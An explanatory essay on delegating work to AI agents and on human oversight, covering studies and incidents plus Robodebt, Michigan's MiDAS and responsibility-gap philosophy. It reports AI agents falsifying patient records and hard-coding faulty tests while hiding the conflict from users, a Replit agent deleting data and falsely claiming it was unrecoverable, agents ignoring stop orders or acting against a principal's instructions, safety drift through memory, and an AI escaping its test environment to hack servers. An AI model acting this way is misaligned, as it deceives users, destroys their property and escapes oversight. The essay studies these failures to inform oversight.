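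The evidence for moral cost as the explanation is weaker. The researchers also asked participants about their moral emotions, such as guilt, and found no clear pattern.

The machines in these two studies were simple algorithms that couldn't invent a way to cheat or refuse to cheat. The results therefore show what people ask for when they can be vague, but they don't show how an LLM would respond to a vague request.

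### When the agent could refuse

In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions for the same task in ordinary language, once for a human agent and once for a machine. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between those written for humans and those written for machines. This is close to the rate for explicit rules, perhaps because people who write an instruction usually have to say what they want.

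The human and machine agents differed much more in whether they obeyed. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a summary of the research, reports that GPT-4 complied with 93% of requests for full cheating and people with 42%. About half of the human agents refused, although they earned a bonus for complying. A manager who wants a false report normally has to find a clerk willing to write it, and an obedient machine removes that obstacle.

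Köbis and colleagues then added warnings to the instructions of four models released in 2023 and 2024. Without a warning, Llama 3.3 obeyed 79% of requests for full cheating, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet obeyed 98%. A general reminder about fairness and integrity made GPT-4 refuse most of the time. The three newer models mostly kept cheating unless the researchers added an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls at the end of the user's instructions.

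A retailer would struggle to use this remedy because it can only ban misconduct it has foreseen, and it wants an adaptable agent to handle situations it hasn't foreseen. A user who wants the agent to cheat won't tell it not to.

The fourth study replaced the die with a tax return. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, with a 35% tax going to the Red Cross. GPT-4 complied with 61% of requests for full evasion, compared with 26% for people. Principals also intended to declare slightly less of their income when a machine filed the return (82.9%) than when a person did (85.0%).

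Newer models vary more. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, simulated a founder who is closing his company and wants to hide from investors a $35,000 payment to himself. He asks an agent on his laptop to tidy up the records. In 20 runs per model, DeepSeek V4 tampered with the records every time, GPT-5.5 did so 13 times, Claude Opus 4.8 once and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never.

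Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these results, because they searched for scenarios that produced failures. Some of them also work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. But the differences between models are large enough to suggest that LLMs don't inevitably obey dishonest requests.

### Cheating that nobody requested

In those experiments, somebody wanted the dishonest result. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) tested what agents do when they are given a target but not asked to cheat, in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, which they have since updated with newer models.

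In one scenario, an agent recruits patients for a clinical trial. Its instructions say that it must invite only patients who meet the medical criteria, and that the trial needs 50 of them a day to avoid cancellation. The database contains 30 eligible patients and 25 whose test result is 10.5, just above the cut-off of 10.0. Without evidence, the model Minimax-M2.7 called the 25 results probable data entry errors and replaced them with lower numbers. The research organisation had delegated recruitment, and the agent decided on its own to falsify medical records.

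Across 40 scenarios, Claude Opus 4.7 committed no such violations, while GPT-5.5 committed them in 21.2% of runs and Grok 4.20 in 62.8%. Nine of the 12 models committed them in at least a quarter of their runs. Each scenario had two versions, one that demanded the target result and one that only made it attractive. The softer version didn't reliably reduce violations. GPT-5.5 broke the rules in 10 of 40 runs with the softer version and 7 of 40 with the stricter one, a difference small enough to be chance.

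In one comparison, the models manipulated data in 66.7% of runs when their role was to prepare a journal submission, but in only 4.5% when it was to prepare a grant renewal, although the work was nearly identical. A company that tests an agent in one job therefore can't assume it will behave the same way in a similar one.

These scenarios are artificial, and other LLMs judged the results without human checks. Li and colleagues describe the benchmark as a stress test, so its percentages don't estimate how often agents cheat at work.

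A newer experiment used programming tasks that no honest agent could complete. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) gave each agent a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. In one task, the agent had to write a program that identifies leap years by the calendar rule, but one test wrongly expected 1900 to be a leap year. The researchers told the agent that its program would be accepted once it passed all the tests, and mentioned three failed attempts. The agent could either report the contradiction or cheat, usually by writing a special answer for the faulty test.

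The agents worked in teams with a scripted teammate. When this teammate stayed silent, they cheated 62.9% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never did, while GPT-5.6 Sol always did. The overall rate was 66.2% when the teammate said it had cheated and 55.7% when it said it had reported the problem, so other agents can also influence how an agent uses its discretion.

A companion study, *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), looked at what cheating agents told the user. The agents clearly explained the conflict between two requirements in only 72 of 264 cases (27%). In the rest, the user would have seen five passed tests without a clear explanation that the agent had decided which requirement to follow.

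### What Replit's customer authorised

In July 2025, an AI coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's data. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) retells the case from Fortune's reporting. The customer, an entrepreneur and investor named Lemkin, was building a prototype on top of a database of business contacts. He set limits for the agent and wrote the most important ones in capital letters. On the ninth day, it deleted 1,206 records of executives and made up 4,000 users. It also told him, falsely, that the deleted data couldn't be recovered.

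Huang distinguishes between the task a person authorises, the operations an agent chooses and the outcome. Two other incidents that he describes fit the same scheme. One involved Amazon's own coding tool, and the other involved OpenClaw, software that gives an AI agent broad access to a person's accounts:

| Agent | What the person authorised | What the agent chose to do | What resulted |
|---|---|---|---|
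| Replit's coding agent | Building a prototype within stated limits | Deleting records and inventing others | 1,206 records deleted, and a customer misled about recovering them |
| Amazon's coding tool | Help with programming | Deleting and recreating a cloud environment | A 13-hour outage |
| OpenClaw | Suggesting which emails to archive or delete, without acting | Deleting emails in bulk | Lost messages, until the owner shut the program down by hand |

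Lemkin did delegate the project, and he presumably expected the agent to change the database as it worked. But authority to build a prototype doesn't include authority to delete the data it runs on, even if the agent's tools let it do both.

Huang argues that checks on single operations miss this kind of harm, because each step looks plausible and the damage comes from the sequence. That seems wrong for the Replit case, because deleting 1,206 records is a conspicuous operation. A requirement to ask before deleting anything could have stopped it.

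His argument works better for harm that builds up slowly. Suppose the refund agent makes 400 exceptions of $150 each in a month. Every payment is below the $200 limit and has a sympathetic reason, but together they cost $60,000 and amount to a new refund policy. An employee could approve all 400 without deciding that the policy should change.

Huang also proposes that an instruction defines a task only if the principal can formally specify the expected outcome; otherwise, the principal has granted a licence. This test is too strict, since it would turn most useful delegation into a licence. The retailer gave its agent discretion because it couldn't specify the right refund for every customer in advance, but it could still say which outcomes it would never accept, such as the loss of its customer database.

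### Agents that change after approval

An agent can also become less safe after the principal has tested and approved it. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied agents that change through what they remember, the tools they build, retraining, or changes to how they organise their work. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, looked only at memory, and the notes came entirely from harmless tasks. In both studies, the agents usually became less safe:

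| Study | What changed | What the researchers measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | Qwen3-Coder-480B saved strategies from programming tasks | Harmful programming requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Shao and colleagues | Software reorganised the steps of an agent running on Qwen2.5-72B to improve its coding | Harmful programming requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% |
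| Zhao and colleagues | GPT-4o saved notes from web tasks | Harmful web requests carried out | 37% | 50% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Claude 4.5 Sonnet saved notes from web tasks | Harmful web requests carried out | 17% | 23% |

The models' parameters stayed the same in all four rows. Zhao and colleagues think the notes made the agents less safe because they record how to complete tasks but include little about when to stop. To check this, they replaced the notes with additional instructions of the same length. GPT-4o's rate then stayed near its original level, at 38%, so the effect came from the notes' content rather than the amount of text. Giving the agent more notes at once made it less safe, even though each note was harmless by itself.

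This weakens one advantage of memory. An accountant can open the invoice agent's notes and correct a false one, but in this case she might read every note, find nothing wrong and still have a less cautious agent. The agents didn't regain their caution with time, even in runs of more than 800 steps. Adding notes about refused requests helped, but it also made the agents refuse harmless requests.

Shao and colleagues also simulated a customer service agent for 100 rounds and tested it every ten. Its behaviour remained stable until round 60, when it suddenly got much worse, so a retailer that tested it at round 50 would have found nothing wrong. The logs recorded that shortly before the decline, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it treated refunds as a way to get good ratings. In delegation theory's terms, that one rating had increased the agent's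 bias.

This was one simulation with an older model and ten test questions, so it can't show how often such a change happens. In a larger test with seven models, agents whose memory linked a shortcut to past success took harmful shortcuts in 71.8% of cases on average, while agents without that memory never did. The researchers wrote those memories themselves, so the test shows how easily a misleading history can sway an agent, but not how often an agent would acquire one.

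Reusing tools caused problems too. Eight models each got 25 pairs of tasks, where a tool made for the first task might be unsafe for the second. On average, they handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time. In another example, an agent wrote a program to remove names and phone numbers from customer records and later used it on medical records, although any approval for the first use didn't cover the second. The program left in ages and postcodes, which can be enough to identify a patient.

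Changes can also be too gradual for anyone to notice. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which each new version of an agent follows its safety rules 1% less often than the last. After 50 versions, compliance has fallen by about 40%. No single step would stand out, especially if testers compared each version only with the one before it. The paper also argues that safety tends to decline when a system is scored only on performance, because a check that slows the agent down then looks like a fault.

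*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out that what one agent has learned can spread to others. Suppose the retailer's agents share a memory, and one with a $200 limit records that customers rarely dispute a decision after two days. An agent that handles furniture worth thousands of dollars might read that note and start closing cases early. The retailer approved both agents, but it never approved letting one influence the other in this way.

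The developer can cause a similar change by releasing a new model. Li and colleagues compared older and newer models from nine product families and found that the newer models committed fewer violations in five families but more in four. The violation rate rose from 6.3% for GPT-5.1 to 21.2% for GPT-5.5. A company that approved an agent running on GPT-5.1 and then accepted the update to GPT-5.5 would have had a more capable agent that broke rules more often.

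Most of the experiments on memory and tools used models from 2024 and 2025 in research software. They mainly measured whether agents refuse harmful requests, which a refund agent will rarely get. The experiments are good evidence that an agent's behaviour can change without anyone intending it, but much weaker evidence of how far a commercial agent would drift in a year.

### Misunderstanding, poor instructions or disregard

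When an agent does something nobody authorised, it may have misunderstood the situation, received poor instructions or disregarded a clear limit. The cause determines both the remedy and who has to explain the action.

Poor instructions partly explain how the agents behaved on the impossible programming tasks. The agents were told that the task would be accepted once all the tests passed, and they weren't explicitly forbidden to write special answers for the faulty test. An agent that wrote one arguably did what the instructions rewarded. The agents that didn't mention the contradiction are harder to excuse, since reporting it would have let the user decide what to do.

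Nobody can list everything an agent shouldn't do. Lynch and colleagues mention a real incident in which an OpenClaw agent published a personal attack on a volunteer programmer who had rejected its code. Few people would think to forbid that, and an employer wouldn't normally have to tell a human employee not to do it.

Misunderstanding explains less of what Li and colleagues observed, because the agents' instructions stated the limits. When the researchers later asked the models to judge their own violations, the models recognised them as unethical in 247 of 298 cases (83%). This suggests that the models usually knew enough to see the problem. It doesn't prove that they applied that knowledge during the task, since a question about ethics draws attention to concerns they may have neglected while pursuing a target. The model that rewrote the patients' test results had first given itself an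 innocent explanation.

An agent can also disregard limits for good reasons. In one of the fraud simulations, GPT-5.5 discovered what the founder was hiding and told the company's lawyer. The founder ordered it to stop, but it warned the investors anyway. Many people would sympathise, but the founder had not delegated that decision, and a mistaken accusation would have been hard to take back. Under OpenAI's published rules, its models should refuse to help in such a case rather than act as an enforcer.

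The OpenClaw email case doesn't fit neatly under any of the three causes. The owner had clearly told the agent not to act until she said so, but according to Huang, the agent's memory system dropped the instruction. The agent can't have disregarded a limit that was no longer in its context, so the fault lay in the software that managed its memory. However, the owner also sent several commands to stop while the agent was deleting her emails, and if those reached the model, it disregarded them.

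Ozer and colleagues note that in 2026 developers disclosed that other agents had concealed mistakes and invented data. Poor instructions might explain some of the invented data, but a principal should hardly need to tell an agent to report its mistakes.

An investigator can sometimes tell the causes apart by repeating a task with the limit stated more clearly. If the agent then complies, the original instructions were probably at fault, and if it still crosses the limit, it becomes more likely that the agent disregarded them. But the test does not show what the principal wanted. A manager who told an agent to halve the number of open complaints can say afterwards that she never meant it to close them unanswered. That may be true, or she may have kept the instruction vague for the same reason that people in the die-roll study turned the dial towards profit.

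## What human review catches and what it misses

Companies and governments usually guard against an agent's bad decisions by having a person review them. She can approve each action before the agent takes it, watch the agent and interrupt when something looks wrong, or audit a sample of its decisions afterwards. Each form of review makes different demands on her:

| Form of review | Information | Time | Competence | Power to stop |
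|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | The proposed action and the evidence for it | Enough for every case, while the agent waits | Could decide the case herself | Can refuse without having to justify the delay |
| Watching and interrupting | A live view, with a signal when something is unusual | Continuous attention, and a reaction faster than the harm | Can tell a detour from a mistake | A stop control that works at once |
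| Auditing samples | Complete records, including refusals and what happened later | Days or weeks | Could decide the cases, and can spot patterns across them | Can reopen decisions and suspend the agent |

People often combine these forms. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers who work with software agents. The developers set controls in advance, planned tasks with the agent, monitored it, and reviewed its finished work. Setting controls and planning can prevent some mistakes, but an agent can still go wrong while carrying out a sensible plan.

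### The arithmetic of checking

Suppose the retailer's refund agent decides 1,000 complaints a day and gets 20 of them wrong. If each review takes two minutes, checking every decision takes about 33 hours of work a day, which is more than four full-time jobs. If the reviewers catch half of the errors, 10 still get through, and each error caught takes more than three hours of review.

Reviewers can also add errors. If they wrongly overturn 1% of the 980 correct decisions, they create about 10 new errors, as many as they caught. The retailer would then pay for 33 hours of review a day and get as many wrong decisions as before.

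A random 5% sample takes only 100 minutes to review. It contains one error a day on average, so a reviewer who catches half of them finds one every two days. This helps almost none of the customers whose complaints the agent got wrong, but it helps the retailer estimate how often the agent errs. If the agent changed and its error rate doubled, the reviewer would find about five errors in the first week instead of two or three, which could easily be chance. After 20 working days she would have found about 20 instead of 10, which is unlikely to be chance, but by then the agent would have made 800 errors instead of 400.

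Someone who watches the agent live can't examine every decision if it makes 1,000 in an eight-hour day, or one every 29 seconds. She has to rely on signals such as an unusually large refund. ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?* recommends that reviewers focus on high-impact decisions, unfamiliar cases, conflicting evidence and actions that are hard to reverse.

Suppose software flags the 100 riskiest refund decisions each day, and these contain half of the errors. Reviewing them takes 200 minutes and catches five errors, which is 40 minutes per error instead of 200. The saving depends on how good the flags are. An agent that consistently misjudges hospital stays may never trigger a flag, so the retailer still needs to review a random sample to find the errors the flags miss.

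### Why reviewers approve mistakes

Human reviewers may catch fewer than half of the errors, because people tend to defer to automated systems and examine cases less closely themselves. Psychologists call this *automation bias*. It can lead someone to overlook a problem because the system gave no warning, or to follow the system's advice despite evidence against it. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, cites a study of London police officers who used live facial recognition. They judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were.

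People make similar mistakes with AI agents. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's program passed the supplied checks but contained a hidden defect, such as a failure to meet a less obvious requirement. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functionality, but they fixed only 28 of 71 hidden defects (39%). In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the program at 4 or 5 out of 5.

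Programming skill seemed to help. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners fixed 17%, although these groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, so a company can't count on its staff becoming better reviewers just by using agents often.

Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect, compared with 5.8 minutes where they didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so the difference doesn't prove that slower reviewers catch more.

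Alertness also seemed to fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task in which the agent's program had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct program came in between. These numbers are small, and overall, participants did no better after a visible failure than before one. Their fix rate rose from 28% in the first half of the experiment to 51% in the second, after Dissanayake and colleagues had shown them how their first three programs had done. Practice may explain part of this, but telling reviewers what they missed takes little effort and is worth trying.

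Better explanations from the agent may help less than expected. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking an agent that browses the web. Participants often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable. The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With it, people found errors faster, but their judgements were hardly more accurate, and they were more confident when they missed an error. Each study had only 12 participants, so the researchers could have missed a modest improvement in accuracy.

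Research on earlier AI systems gives similar reasons for caution. In a 2024 review of 106 experiments, Vaccaro et al. found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The pair can still do better than the weaker of the two, so this doesn't mean that adding a reviewer usually does harm. But if the refund agent is already more accurate than the retailer's staff, the retailer can't assume that staff review will improve the agent's decisions.

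A retailer also needs to know how well its own reviewers do. It can measure this more reliably by secretly adding some wrong decisions and counting how many the reviewers catch than by looking at how often they approve. Airports test security staff in much the same way, by inserting false images of weapons into X-ray scans. One executive told ITPro that if people approve 99% of what an AI proposes, the review is probably a rubber stamp. But in the refund example, a perfect reviewer would approve 98% of the decisions, and one who catches half of the errors would approve 99%.

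### When a reviewer makes a bad system acceptable

Green argues that requiring human review can do more harm than good. He surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, so an agency can satisfy their wording by having someone sign each decision. Another 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion. The remaining seven call for "meaningful" human involvement, which roughly means that reviewers can overrule the system, understand how it works and weigh other information. None of the seven gives a standard for judging whether a review is meaningful.

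Green concludes from the research that people can't reliably do what these policies require. They follow bad advice and also reject good advice. In several parts of the United States, for example, judges often overrode an algorithm's recommendations to release defendants before trial, which raised detention rates. Requiring review that doesn't work gives false reassurance. An agency can then adopt a faulty system because a human makes the final decision, and the agency and its supplier can blame that human when something goes wrong.

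Some evidence does favor human review. Green cites a study in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their screening tool's errors. Rather than let algorithms decide alone, he proposes that an agency should first justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that the planned form of review works, and get public approval before it starts. This would slow agencies down, but it would make them test their reviewers before relying on them.

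### What Robodebt automated

Governments have the longest record of automating decisions about people, and Bovens and Zouridis described how this moved discretion from the caseworkers who met clients to the people who designed the systems. This limits what a reviewer can find by checking single cases. A supervisor may notice when one caseworker misreads income records, because her decisions differ from her colleagues'. But if a designer builds the same misreading into the software, every decision is consistent, and a reviewer who checks whether the system applied its rule will find no error.

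Australia's Robodebt scheme, which was meant to recover overpaid welfare benefits, had this problem. It relied heavily on *income averaging*, which spread a person's annual income evenly over the year, although the correct benefit depended on earnings in each fortnight. Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then claimed benefits while studying for six months with no income. Averaging gave her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, so she seemed to have earned money on benefits without reporting it. *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, in The Conversation, explains that the method assumed stable earnings, which many people on benefits don't have.

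In July 2016 the Department of Human Services launched an online system that, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, automated much of the investigation. A royal commission, a public inquiry with strong powers, later found that no human had played a meaningful part in calculating these debts or notifying people of them. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the finding.

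People could contest a debt, but the burden was on them. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes recipients who couldn't respond to the letters because of disadvantage, disability or distress. Others appealed, and tribunals repeatedly rejected income averaging, but the scheme continued.

By the end of 2016, the scheme was also under heavy public criticism. Yet roughly four-fifths of its reviews of welfare recipients came after that. Figures in the Australian Government's response to the commission show about 220,000 reviews before 2017 and about 929,000 afterwards. The government needed someone with the power and will to stop the scheme more than it needed better error detection.

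*Accountability and justice*, a report calling for the royal commission, estimated that the government had raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. It adds that the government pursued about 381,000 of them, often through private debt collectors, to repay almost A$752 million. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019. *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* recounts that in 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced all debts based on averaging to zero. The commission reported in July 2023, seven years after the online system started.

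### Michigan's test of computers and investigators

Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MiDAS to identify benefit fraud and impose penalties. Between October 2013 and August 2015, MiDAS decided many cases without human involvement and sent others to an investigator. The agency later reviewed the cases that nobody had appealed, so its figures allow a rough comparison of the two groups.

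The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings that the computer had made alone, and 44% of the 22,589 in which an investigator had taken part (*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017). (The 93% often given in news reports came from an earlier, partial review.) The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, but the gap is so large that the investigators probably prevented many false accusations. That counts against the strongest reading of Green's argument, that human review is useless. But his warning about false reassurance also applies, because a fraud investigation that is wrong 44% of the time is a very poor safeguard.

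The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's interim report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), helps explain why the investigators missed so much. It covers about half of the cases that involved staff. In 72% of the reversals, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a quarter and concluded that she must have worked while claiming benefits. This is much the same mistake as in Robodebt. An investigator who accepted averaged wages as evidence could examine a case carefully and still confirm a false accusation.

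Michigan's automated unemployment claims system accused people of fraud, and few of them appealed. Appeals settled 4,955 cases, about 7% of the total. Those who appealed usually won. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that state auditors found fraud confirmed in only 8% of appeals. The auditors also found that the agency had failed to give people proper notice, so they couldn't appeal in time.

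Even a prompt appeal might not help. The Michigan Supreme Court's opinion in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) describes how the agency told Grant Bauserman in December 2014 that he owed $19,910. He protested in time, but the agency took his tax refund the following June, before reviewing the information he had submitted. In September it declared its decision null and void, and it later returned his money.

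The agency reviewed the cases of 49,910 people and found that about 40,000 had been falsely accused of fraud. It said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received too much money but hadn't intended to cheat.

Michigan reassigned the director of its Unemployment Insurance Agency to "special projects" in January 2017 (Associated Press, 2017) and later began refunding $20.8 million. It also dropped criminal charges against 186 people. In 2022 the state's supreme court ruled that people could sue the state for damages over such violations of their rights. The resulting $20 million settlement got final approval in January 2024 and covered only about 3,000 people, according to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (2024).

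### Which lessons apply to adaptive agents

Some of the failures of Robodebt and MiDAS came from following fixed rules. An adaptive agent could have detected that the student's income stopped when her course began, and asked her for payslips. A system that can respond to unusual circumstances is less likely to make this particular mistake 433,000 times.

But a mistake in an agent's instructions can also affect every case it handles. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, argues that officials who review an agent's output often can't see the goals and trade-offs that shaped it. He calls it a fallacy to expect accountability from reviewing outcomes when the important choices came earlier. If the retailer tells its agent to reduce the cost of refunds, an employee who reviews the refusals may find each one defensible without asking whether the target is too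 strict. The retailer should therefore review the target as well as the refusals.

Appeals are a weak check on AI agents too. If an agent wrongly refuses a customer, she may not know she can complain, or may not think a $30 lamp is worth the effort. So a low number of complaints is poor evidence that the agent decides well.

Correcting past decisions would probably be harder with an adaptive agent. Once Michigan's officials knew that averaging was wrong, they could search for every case that depended on it. An agent might wrongly refuse one customer because of a bad note, another because it misread a photograph and a third because her message was badly written. Finding one of these errors wouldn't reveal the others, so the retailer might have to examine all the refusals, or at least a large sample, to find the customers it should repay.

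Audits of agents also go out of date faster than audits of fixed rules. A sample of MiDAS decisions from early 2014 would have been a good guide to its decisions in 2015, if nobody changed the rules. With an agent that saves notes or moves to a new model, a sample from March may be a poor guide to its decisions in June. The retailer needs to record which versions of the model, instructions and memory the agent used for each decision, so it can separate results from before and after a change.

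### Intervening only when it matters

Nobody can check everything, and Anthropic argues that overseers don't need to approve every action as long as they can intervene when it matters. This fits its data on experienced users, who approve fewer steps in advance but interrupt more often. The approach suits a coding agent whose user can restore an earlier version of a file. It also suits small refunds that a retailer wrongly refuses, because an auditor can find some of them later and the retailer can then pay those customers.

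Relying on people to intervene only when it matters assumes that they will recognise when it does. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment readily noticed when a program failed its checks, but they missed most of the hidden defects. An overseer who intervenes only when something looks wrong will have the same weakness, so she also needs to review some of the agent's work at random.

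The approach also fails when harm happens faster than a person can react. Suppose the invoice agent starts sending a payment to the wrong bank account every 30 seconds. If an accountant notices after ten minutes, 20 payments have already gone out. That may be tolerable if the bank can recall them. But if the agent emails the customer database to a stranger, stopping it a second later won't undo the leak.

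Approval in advance is worth the time for actions that are hard to undo. The agent that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied asks the user before it does anything irreversible and otherwise continues without asking. If 10 of the refund agent's 1,000 daily decisions are irreversible, a reviewer could spend ten minutes on each and need 100 minutes a day, the same as for the 5% sample. But somebody has to identify these decisions beforehand, and an agent that misjudges a case may also misjudge whether its action can be undone.

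Reversing a decision doesn't always undo the harm to the person affected. Michigan returned the money it had wrongly taken, but Carr describes claimants who had meanwhile lost their homes or gone bankrupt. If the state had waited for a proper review before collecting, it would have lost some time and perhaps some money. An agency that wants to rely on later correction should delay the harmful part of a decision until the person affected has had a real chance to contest it.

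Some decisions must be made too quickly for a person to approve them or usefully interrupt them. An agent that defends a computer network may have to disconnect a machine within seconds, and if the machine runs hospital equipment, a mistake could be impossible to undo. An audit afterward can only help with later attacks, so the hospital has to decide beforehand which machines the agent may disconnect.

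## Whether learning machines leave nobody responsible

Some philosophers argue that when a machine that learns harms someone, it may be unfair to hold any human responsible. They call this a *responsibility gap*.

Suppose a payment company uses an AI agent to look for fraud. At first the agent only recommends which accounts to close, and a reviewer approves or rejects each recommendation. The agent saves notes on the approved closures. Several involve fake funeral appeals, in which a fraudster collects small sums from strangers and withdraws the total at once. After three months, a manager lets the agent close accounts by itself. A week later, a woman collects €4,000 from 80 people for her neighbour's funeral, which is real. When she tries to withdraw the money, the agent closes her account, and she can't pay the undertaker.

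The manager never told the agent to treat funeral collections as fraud. The reviewer approved only correct closures. The developer sold a model that had no rule about funerals.

### The argument from control

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), started this debate. His argument has roughly four steps:

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if she had enough control over it, which requires being able to predict how it would behave.
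2. Some machines change the rules they act on while they are in use.
3. Nobody can sufficiently predict or control what such a machine will do, including the people who made it and the people who operate it.
4. So the machine will do some harm for which it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible.

Adaptability enters at step 2, and step 3 depends on it. Matthias thinks the operating manual of an ordinary machine passes control from the manufacturer to the user by setting out what the machine will do. The user is responsible for the results if the machine behaves as described, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. But the manual for a machine that rewrites its own rules soon goes out of date. Matthias imagines a lift system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer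 couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had changed its settings since it was installed. Nor could the manufacturer have removed all such errors in advance, because the lift learns by trial and error.

The funeral case has the same structure, since the agent's suspicion of funeral appeals came from notes it saved after the company installed it. But the agent is easier to inspect than the lift. Matthias points out that people could read and correct the rules in older expert systems. The company could likewise have read the agent's notes. Reading them would have given the company some control, though less than it might expect, since an agent can become less cautious even when every note looks harmless.

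Matthias also seems to set too high a standard for prediction. He dismisses statistical knowledge because knowing that 97% of lifts work almost perfectly doesn't guarantee that a given lift will. But suppose the payment company had found in tests that 0.5% of the agent's closures were wrong, and the agent closes 2,000 accounts a month. The company would know that it would lock out about ten honest customers a month, though not which ones. We still blame a driver who runs red lights, even though she doesn't know whom she will hit.

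### Weapons that choose their targets

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies similar reasoning to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, and asks whether the programmers, the commanding officer or the machine is to blame. He argues that the programmers aren't responsible if they warned the army about the weapon's limits, or if its choices came from what it learned after they built it. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The commanding officer isn't responsible if the machine really chose its own target. The machine can't be responsible because nobody can punish something that doesn't suffer.

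Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to fully control them and aren't mature enough to answer for what they do.

Matthias thinks that society can't do without learning machines and will have to change its moral practice and laws. Sparrow concludes instead that armies shouldn't use autonomous weapons, because he thinks we owe it even to our enemies that someone can answer for the decision to kill them.

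Sparrow's argument applies much less to the payment company's agent. He accepts that the officer may answer for a weapon that is merely unpredictable, just as she answers for artillery shells that land off target. His argument applies only when a machine acts on ends of its own. The company gave the fraud agent its goal, so by Sparrow's standard the manager could probably answer for the closure.

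### Answering for the decision to use it

The manager chose to let the agent close accounts, though she didn't choose to close this woman's. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that a car company's manager can be culpable for putting a vehicle on the road if he knows that nobody can sufficiently predict its behaviour. This challenges step 1, because it places the relevant control in the decision to use the machine.

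An incident from July 2026 supports this reply. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) describes how an AI system that OpenAI was testing escaped its test environment through an unknown vulnerability and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions over several days, which no human had directed individually. But OpenAI had told the system to pursue advanced hacking, made it less likely to refuse, and relied on containment that failed. OpenAI can answer for those three decisions even if it did not foresee the vulnerability.

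The manager's responsibility depends on how carefully she made her decision. If she switched on automatic closure without testing it or giving customers a quick way to appeal, she is to blame. If she tested the agent on thousands of old cases and offered appeals within an hour, she may have done all anyone could reasonably ask. Simpson and Müller, whose view Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, compare this to a bridge that collapses although its builders took every reasonable precaution, in which case nobody is culpable and society accepts that. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that it is still unclear what reasonable care means for AI, and that engineers shouldn't settle it alone. Their objection is a good reason to work out a standard, but it doesn't show that a standard is impossible.

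Someone could also accept responsibility in advance. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, call this "blank check" responsibility and require that the person accepting it have sufficiently high standing. A director of the payment company could agree to answer for every closure, foreseen or not. This would remove some of the unfairness that worried Sparrow, because the director could have refused. She would then owe the woman an explanation and a remedy. But her agreement can't make her guilty of a mistake she had no way to prevent.

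### Is anything missing?

Tigard denies that there is a gap in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020). Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), summarises the argument as covering two cases. If we can trace the harm to a human, that person is responsible and there is no gap. If we can't, and the machine isn't a suitable target for blame either, it was a mistake to demand that someone take the blame.

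The first possibility covers many cases, because people already answer for others they can't fully predict. Danaher mentions proposals to treat machines like subordinates or trained animals. A dog's owner answers for a bite she didn't expect, because she chose the dog, trained it and held the lead. The manager is in a similar position.

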